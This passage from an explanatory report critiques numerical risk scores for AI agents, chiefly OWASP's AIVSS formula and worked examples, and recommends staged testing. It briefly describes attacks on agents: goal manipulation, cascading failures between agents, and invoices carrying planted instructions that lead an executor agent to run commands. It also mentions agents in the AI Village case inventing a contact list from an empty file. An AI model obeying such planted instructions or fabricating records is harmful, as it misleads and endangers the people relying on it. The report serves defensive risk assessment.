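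The paper also scores the same loan-review agent twice and gets a total of 77 both times, even though the points for human oversight differ. One passage adds 30 points for no oversight, and the other adds 10 for partial oversight.

AIVSS is a scoring system from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Version 0.8 (2026) starts with a flaw's score under CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for the severity of software flaws, and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

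AIVSS = [base + (10 − base) × (factors ÷ 10) × threat] × mitigation

*Factors* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for traits such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and interaction with other agents. *Threat* defaults to 0.97, the value for a flaw with a demonstrated exploit. *Mitigation* ranges from 0.67 for strong safeguards to 1 for weak or absent ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a message through a customer-service agent that makes the agents behind it fail. The base score is 7.1 and the ratings add up to 8, so with no mitigation the score is 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 9.35, which OWASP rounds to 9.4. The rating for interaction with other agents contributes only 0.28, so if it were zero, the score would be 9.1, which is still critical. The base score already includes the harm to the later agents, so the formula partly counts the spread twice.

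### Setting priorities without false precision

A company with hundreds of agents can't test every pair, so it has to choose what to test first. A shared scoring rule makes that choice more consistent than relying on each manager's intuition, and it opens the assumptions to criticism. KYA, for instance, shows a named code for every multiplier it applies, so a reviewer who disagrees with a score can see which judgment to challenge.

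Scores can also help people choose what kind of fix to try. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The base score is 2.1, but the AIVSS score is 7.1. Since most of the increase comes from the agent's traits, OWASP recommends limiting its autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw. That advice could be right even if the 7.1 has no precise meaning.

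The main danger is that people will mistake a score of 9.4 for a measurement. OWASP tells users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. Yet its formula adds ten ratings as if a step from 0 to 0.5 meant the same for every trait. A manager who sees only the final score won't know that equally reasonable ratings might have produced a different one.

AIVSS may also be a poor way to set priorities. OWASP works through ten examples whose base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity levels. Under AIVSS, seven are critical and three are high. The examples assume no mitigation and illustrate risks that OWASP considers important, so high scores are expected. But a company that got similar results for its own systems would have little idea which of the seven critical problems to fix first.

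A simple safeguard is to vary each chosen number within a plausible range and see whether the decision changes. The KYA agent that went from 57 to 68 would need extra review under almost any multiplier. For the agent that went from 63 to 94, the company should find out how often attackers can make it run code before relying on the critical label. These scores are reasonable for deciding what to test first, but they can't show that a system is safe enough to deploy.

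### Testing in stages

In a 2025 report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues recommend building up evidence gradually when numerical risk estimates are weak. The report covers six ways groups of agents fail, including cascading errors, agents conforming to each other, and similar models failing together. It advises companies to start with simulations and then expose the system to real consequences in stages. It also recommends comparing evidence from simulation, observation, benchmarks and red-teaming at each stage, because each method can miss problems that another finds.

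The August 2026 report helps explain why better numbers are scarce. Industry representatives consulted for it suggested that few companies outside programming deliberately connect their agents. If so, there can't be many incident records for calibrating a multiplier. Qualitative analysis is still possible. In the AI Village case, tracing the invented contact list back to an empty file shows that the agents needed a way to check who had created the file and from what. A designer can add that check without knowing how often agents make this mistake.

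To test the reader and executor, a company could first replay old invoices with planted instructions in a simulation. It could then connect the executor to copies of the company's machines, and later run a small pilot in which an employee approves every command. The first two stages would show how often the executor obeys a compromised reader. ATAG's path calculation needs that rate, but its database of published attacks can't supply it. The pilot would show how many harmful requests turn up in ordinary work and how many the employee notices.
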